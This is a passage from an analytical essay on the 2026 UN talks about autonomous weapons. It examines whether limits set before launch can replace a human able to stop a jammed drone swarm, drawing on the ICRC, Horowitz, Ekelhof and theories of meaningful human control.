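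The report also describes the parts as "operating together", replacing the earlier phrase "functionally integrated". EJIL: Talk! argues that the new wording could cover loosely connected sensors and processors whose roles change during an operation. In a swarm, an unarmed relay or a reconnaissance drone that passes on target positions might then count as part of the weapon. States that have joined Additional Protocol I might have to include it in the legal review the protocol requires for new weapons.

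It is unclear from accounts of the final report whether it kept the clause on deactivation. During the final session, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to keep the chair's draft wording on the ability to deactivate or neutralise a weapon. It later concluded that the final report did not fully reflect the progress made but was a sufficient basis for negotiations (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026). The South Korean magazine Hankyoreh 21 was more critical, reporting that phrases on human control and protection had been dropped (*‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* [Will AI weapons with a lower threshold for human control be a disaster?], 2026).

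At least some of the measures on human judgement and control in paragraph 36 of the July draft seem to have survived. A United Nations transcript records Türkiye's understanding that paragraph 36(d) does not prevent a weapon from acting autonomously within limits a person has authorised beforehand. On that reading, a drone could continue without contact as long as it stayed within those limits. Türkiye also said it accepted the text as a technical reference, not as a statement of settled customary law.

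### What the November conference decided

The convention's member states then had to decide whether to turn this work into a treaty. A group of seven countries wanted 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that Peru's ambassador, Elmer Schialer, proposed a slower schedule of 15 days in each of 2027 and 2028. On 29 October, 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the issue. The vote showed broad support but did not create binding rules.

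The review conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented consensus among the 128 member states. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that existing law already covers these weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

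The states instead gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide only at the end whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. Jurist reported that the Swiss president of the conference called this a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

The drafters could still close the gap left by "and/or", for example by requiring both a way for people to intervene and a mechanism that works when they can't. But a protocol under this convention binds only the states that accept it, so the United States and Russia could decline to join even if negotiators agreed on one in 2028.

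## Whether pre-set conditions can replace a person able to intervene

The "and/or" in the UN draft would let a state fit a self-destruct timer instead of giving people a way to stop an attack. Those who accept that choice can point to more than a century of weapons that nobody can recall. Opponents answer that a drone can apply only the tests its crew loaded before launch, so it can't respond to unexpected news as a person can.

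### The case for limits set before launch

Nobody can stop a shell once a gun has fired it, and the same is true of many guided missiles. Wood and colleagues list anti-radar, anti-tank and anti-ship weapons that also select the final target themselves, within limits people set in advance. If armies may fire these weapons, it seems odd to forbid a drone that has a camera and operates within a set boundary and time limit only because its radio has stopped working.

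Michael Horowitz, who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09 in 2023, makes a similar argument about US policy in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025). He imagines a future air-to-air missile that uses image recognition to find its own target where communications do not work. A commander authorises the use of force and an operator launches the missile, but nobody can overrule it after launch. Horowitz counts the authorisation and the launch as human judgement, as with today's AIM-120, and says the only difference between the two missiles is the new one's smarter seeker.

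The US government opposes the phrase "meaningful human control" for a related reason. The phrase refers to a disputed standard under which people must keep enough knowledge of the use of force, and enough influence over it, to be responsible for it. According to Horowitz, the phrase implies a level of supervision that many precision-guided weapons do not meet, let alone unguided ones.

Merel Ekelhof, a legal researcher who spoke to more than fifty military practitioners, looks for human control much earlier than the launch. Ekelhof (2018), in *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, describes NATO's targeting process as a cycle of six phases:

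1. The commander turns political goals into military objectives.
2. Staff research possible targets, check the intelligence and the law, and rank the targets.
3. Specialists match each target to a weapon and estimate the harm to civilians.
4. The commander approves the targets and assigns them to units.
5. A unit plans and carries out the attack.
6. Analysts assess the result.

Nobody releases a weapon until the fifth phase. By then, staff may have spent months studying a target such as an oil refinery.

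Ekelhof gives an example in the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), a guest article that does not represent the ICRC's position. An F-16 pilot drops GPS-guided bombs on a military compound hidden by clouds on a rainy night. The pilot relies on the coordinates and on the colleagues who approved the target, and presses the release switch when the aircraft's computer suggests it. Ekelhof uses the term "distributed control" for this arrangement, in which the pilot alone controls very little but the military organisation as a whole controls a great deal.

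Roorda (2015), in *NATO's Targeting Process*, concludes that weapons that carry out targeting tasks without direct human input may be lawful in many situations, if the state follows steps like NATO's and people decide when and how to use them. On this view, a commander who plans a drone attack this way has already exercised control by the time the link fails. CNA (2018), a US research organisation, studied recent operations and found that controlling only the decision to fire would not protect civilians adequately. It recommended safeguards in targeting, policy and testing as well.

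The case for replacing a person able to intervene with pre-set conditions is stronger when those conditions are tight. If twenty drones are allowed to attack only one fenced fuel depot, and only between 3:00 and 3:10 in the morning, the commander can foresee most of what they might do, perhaps better than a gunner can foresee where each shell of a long barrage will land.

### The case against

A pre-set condition covers only what somebody thought of before launch, but a person with a working link can stop the attack because of a phone call or a sudden doubt.

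The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) accepts that people have to make the legal assessment for an autonomous weapon before they activate it. But it requires commanders to ensure that every strike the weapon might make would be lawful, whatever triggers it, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active. They must also allow for all relevant changes they could reasonably foresee. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict limits. It is especially doubtful about complex swarms, whose group behaviour can be hard to predict, and concludes that machine-learning weapons with such unpredictable effects would probably be unlawful in themselves.

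The ICRC also reports that operators supervise almost all of today's autonomous weapons in real time and can intervene. It counts only weapons that select targets themselves, whereas Horowitz includes guided missiles whose target a person has chosen, which is why their accounts seem to conflict.

The comparison with shells weakens as the time without contact grows. The table uses the earlier assumption of one relevant change every 120 minutes on average.

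| Weapon | Time when nobody can stop it | Chance of a relevant change |
|---|---|---|
| Bomb falling from 10 km | 45 seconds | 0.6% |
| Artillery shell | 90 seconds | 1.2% |
| Swarm in the twenty-drone example | 4 minutes | 3.3% |
| Swarm that searches until minute 30 | 24 minutes | 18% |

Time is only part of the difference. A cruise missile flying at 800 km/h takes 75 minutes to cover 1,000 km, and armies have long used cruise missiles that nobody could redirect after launch. But they have mostly aimed them at fixed targets such as bunkers, where relevant changes are much rarer. Also, unlike a gunner, who chooses where to aim each shell, a commander who sends drones to search an area does not choose the vehicle they hit.

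Ekelhof's account of targeting supports another argument against replacing a person with pre-set conditions, although Ekelhof does not make it. Targets and their surroundings keep changing, so staff have to keep updating the intelligence. This process loses much of its value when nobody can send the updates to the drones. If an analyst discovers at minute seven that a building is a clinic, the process has worked as it should, but the drones won't receive the correction.

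Human Rights Watch objects to the American preference for "judgment" over "control", because control covers both the mental judgement and the physical act needed to prevent harm. In the example, the operator can still judge at minute seven that the attack should stop, but the jammer keeps them from acting on that judgement.

Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) give human control three functions: preventing breaches of the laws of war, making people accountable, and ensuring that a moral agent makes decisions affecting people's lives. Careful planning can establish who is accountable and ensure that a person decides to attack, but it does much less to prevent a breach that comes to light after launch. Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* therefore argues that earlier human input "cannot substitute for this control in use".

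### What "tracking" and "tracing" require

Philosophers have tried to say more exactly what control a person needs to be responsible for what a machine does. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) starts from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of everyday responsibility. On that theory, people are responsible for an action if the way they came to do it responds to reasons and is their own. A person acting under a phobia fails the test, because the phobia would produce the same behaviour however good the reasons against it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the theory to people who act through machines, and arrive at two conditions.

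#### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant facts and to the moral reasons of the relevant people. The condition depends on how the system would respond in different circumstances, so getting the right answer by luck is not enough. For example, a drone's software tracks the presence of children if it would detect them when they were there and would not report them when they weren't. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

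The system must also track reasons. If the people responsible had different moral reasons, it should behave differently. Longo explicitly includes their "changing instructions".

A swarm out of contact can still track some facts, such as whether a truck has moved, if its camera and software work. But if the commander changes the order at minute seven, the drones act as they would have anyway, so they no longer track the commander's current reasons.

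A swarm that has lost contact can reasonably be said to still track human reasons. If the commander's reasons at launch included "turn back if people are near the target", a drone that follows this rule is still responding to them. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also allow the relevant reasons to come from designers or lawmakers, and they require only enough responsiveness for the purpose. Tracking is therefore a matter of degree. The swarm cannot track a reason that arises after the last contact unless someone had already made it a condition.

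Designers can also improve tracking by simplifying the surroundings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for self-driving cars that can't safely deal with cyclists. The military equivalent is to use the swarm only where reasons to stop rarely arise, such as at an isolated radar site.

#### Tracing

The tracing condition requires that at least one person who designs or uses the system understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects.

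This person does not have to be in control when the harm happens. A drunk driver may be unable to steer properly when they crash, but they are still responsible because they chose to drink and drive. Similarly, a commander who launches drones knowing that the link will fail at minute six can't escape responsibility by pointing out that nobody could stop the drones at minute nine.

A swarm can therefore meet the tracing condition without a working link. It fails the condition if the necessary understanding is divided among several people. Suppose the programmers know that the person detector fails at dusk but assume that the commander will allow for this. The commander accepts responsibility for the attack but believes the detector works at dusk. Then no one both understands the weakness and feels responsible for its effects. The swarm also fails the condition if nobody knows what eight drones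 will do once jamming has separated them from the other twelve.

#### Someone to blame, but nobody able to stop it

A jammed swarm can pass the tracing test without passing the tracking test. If it hits a clinic, investigators may find a commander who understood the risks and accepted responsibility, even though nobody could have prevented the strike after minute six. Longo describes an "active responsibility gap", which exists when no one is sufficiently aware, capable or motivated to prevent harm. Pre-set conditions and careful records can make it clear who is to blame without closing this gap.

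Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that someone far away in space and time can still be in control, and so reject the demand of critics such as Peter Asaro for a human decision shortly before each attack. But they doubt that existing military procedures are enough, because commanders may not understand the technology well enough to follow them properly. They conclude that a weapon choosing its own attacks in an unstructured environment would not be under meaningful human control, but that future weapons might be if armies limited them to suitable operations.

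### Four reasons to stop at minute seven

The twenty-drone example tests both arguments more concretely. The link fails at minute six, the operator learns of a reason to stop at minute seven, and the strike is due at minute ten. The drones have a boundary 500 m from the target, software that recognises the target and nearby people, and a two-minute authorisation that the operator last renewed at minute six. The table shows which safeguards would stop the strike in four cases. The last column assumes that the link is still working.

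| Reason to stop | Boundary | Detector | Two-minute authorisation | Live order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The target vehicle leaves the area | Yes, if the drones follow the vehicle | Yes, if they look for the vehicle before striking | Yes | Yes |
| Civilians arrive | No | Perhaps | Yes | Yes |
| A ceasefire begins | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The target file proves wrong | No | Not reliably | Yes | Yes |

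The authorisation prevents every mistaken attack here only because its timer is so short that, under this jamming, it cancels all attacks on the target, including the sound ones.

**The vehicle leaves.** A truck driving away at 30 km/h would cross the boundary after a minute and be 1.5 km away by minute ten. Drones chasing it would have to turn back at the boundary. Drones flying to stored coordinates would stay inside it and could hit whatever was now in the truck's place, unless the recognition software detected that the truck had gone. With the camera described earlier, it might do so from about 300 m, in time for a drone that needs three seconds to turn away. Pre-set conditions work well in this case, and would do so even if no person had seen the truck leave.

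If civilians arrive, the drone has to recognise a person, who is much harder to see than a truck. Someone half a metre wide spans about two pixels at 300 m and seven at 75 m. At 75 m the drone has three seconds left, so it must recognise the person at almost the last moment it can still turn away, and poor light could make even that impossible. An operator with the same video would do no better, but in this case someone on the ground told the operator about the civilians at minute seven, almost three minutes before the strike.

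**A ceasefire begins.** Onboard sensors cannot detect a truce agreed during the flight, so the drones can abort the strike because of the truce only if they receive a message from outside.

If the target file labels a clinic as a command post, the onboard checks only confirm the mistake. This is the most awkward case for people who rely on planning, because the planners made the error. Ekelhof warns that failing to vet targets can lead to inadvertent attacks and violations of the laws of war. The main remedy would be better vetting before launch, since a live order helps only if someone finds the error during the flight, which is probably rare.

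Without a link, pre-set conditions work well when the vehicle has left, have uncertain results when civilians arrive, and barely help in the other two cases. The share of wrong strikes they prevent depends on how often each case occurs in real attacks. Good conditions would prevent most wrong strikes if the vehicle had left in ninety of every hundred attacks that need stopping, but few if most wrong strikes began with a bad target file.

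### How flight time, area and target change the answer

Shortening the time out of contact helps in all four cases, including the ceasefire. If a jam-resistant radio kept working until the drones were 1 km from the target, they would be out of contact for 40 seconds instead of four minutes. That is slightly less than Ekelhof's F-16 bomb might take to fall from 10 km. Anyone who accepts the bomb would then need another reason to reject the drones, such as doubts about their software.

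The size of the area matters most when drones choose their own targets. A circle with a radius of 500 m covers 0.8 km², while one with a radius of 2 km covers 12.6 km². If each square kilometre contains five civilian trucks that resemble the target, the small circle contains about four and the large one about 63. A commander might be able to check four trucks before launch, but checking 63 would be much harder, and more would keep driving in during a long search.

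Horowitz and the ICRC largely agree on which types of target suit autonomous weapons. Horowitz finds it easier to imagine reliable autonomous attacks on ships and aircraft than on individual people, and says that "cleaner" surroundings make such weapons more practical. The ICRC gives the example that a weapon searching for an enemy submarine's signature is unlikely to attack a merchant ship by mistake. A weapon searching for ordinary trucks that soldiers have taken over could easily attack similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. When the targets are people, even the meaning of a white flag is disputed, since some states treat it as surrender and others as a request to talk.

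The table combines the three factors. The ratings are judgements, not measurements.

| Attack after losing the link | Time out of contact | Case for relying on conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Radar on an isolated hill | 40 seconds | Strong |
| Fuel depot at night | 4 minutes | Fairly strong |
| Eight approved trucks parked in a village | 4 minutes | Weak |
| Search for military trucks along a public road | 24 minutes | Very weak |
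| Search for individual soldiers | 24 minutes | Weakest |

Only a shorter time out of contact reduces the risk of a strike after a ceasefire. A smaller area and a better choice of target do not help, because a ceasefire makes the strike on the radar as wrong as the strike on the trucks.

### Whether a person on the link could really intervene

Supporters of pre-set conditions can reply that live control is often an illusion. The operator may be watching too many drones, or may notice danger too late to turn them away. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven themselves say that being "in the loop" is not enough if a person has too little information or merely pushes a button when a light comes on. Longo cites research suggesting that rules requiring a human can encourage people to approve whatever the system proposes. The operator then becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure of the whole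 system.

This objection rests on a real weakness. The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* says that to intervene, an operator needs awareness of the situation, enough time, and a mechanism such as a communication link, and that even then supervision is "not a panacea". A working paper from the UN talks, CCW GGE (2019), also uses the word "panacea" but still calls supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements".

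The objection is strongest when a civilian appears in the last few seconds, because a good detector may then react faster than a person. But it is much weaker for the ceasefire and the wrong target file, because the news comes from headquarters and the operator does not need to spot anything on a screen. In the example, the operator has two minutes and 45 seconds to send one order to the whole swarm.

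Stopping an attack also usually requires less knowledge than approving one. An operator needs good reason to believe that all eight trucks are lawful targets before approving a strike on them, but one serious doubt is enough to stop it, and the operator does not have to work out which drone is heading for which truck. Operators will sometimes stop sound attacks because of mistaken doubts, but an operator who stopped only one in three ceasefire strikes would still do better than a boundary and a detector, which would stop none.

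Poor live control is therefore a reason to improve it with better displays, fewer drones per operator or a more robust link, but it does not show that pre-set conditions can replace it. The two safeguards catch different mistakes, and several analysts treat them as separate requirements. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a report by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute and the ICRC, proposes controls on the weapon, controls on where armies use it, and human supervision. *Meaningful Human Control of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Eklund's study for the Swedish Defence Research Agency, also lists control of the context separately from the ability to intervene.

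Under heavy jamming, a commander may not be able to have both pre-set conditions and a person able to intervene. The commander must then choose whether to use drones that rely on conditions alone, use another weapon, or not attack. Horowitz calls autonomous weapons increasingly critical because the United States is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. The drones may be safer than firing a hundred unguided shells at the trucks in the village, because nobody can recall the shells either and a shell can't detect that a truck has left. But if the commander could wait an hour until the trucks are on an empty road, or use a fibre-optic drone that an operator can still stop, the fact that nobody can recall a shell is a poor reason to launch the swarm.
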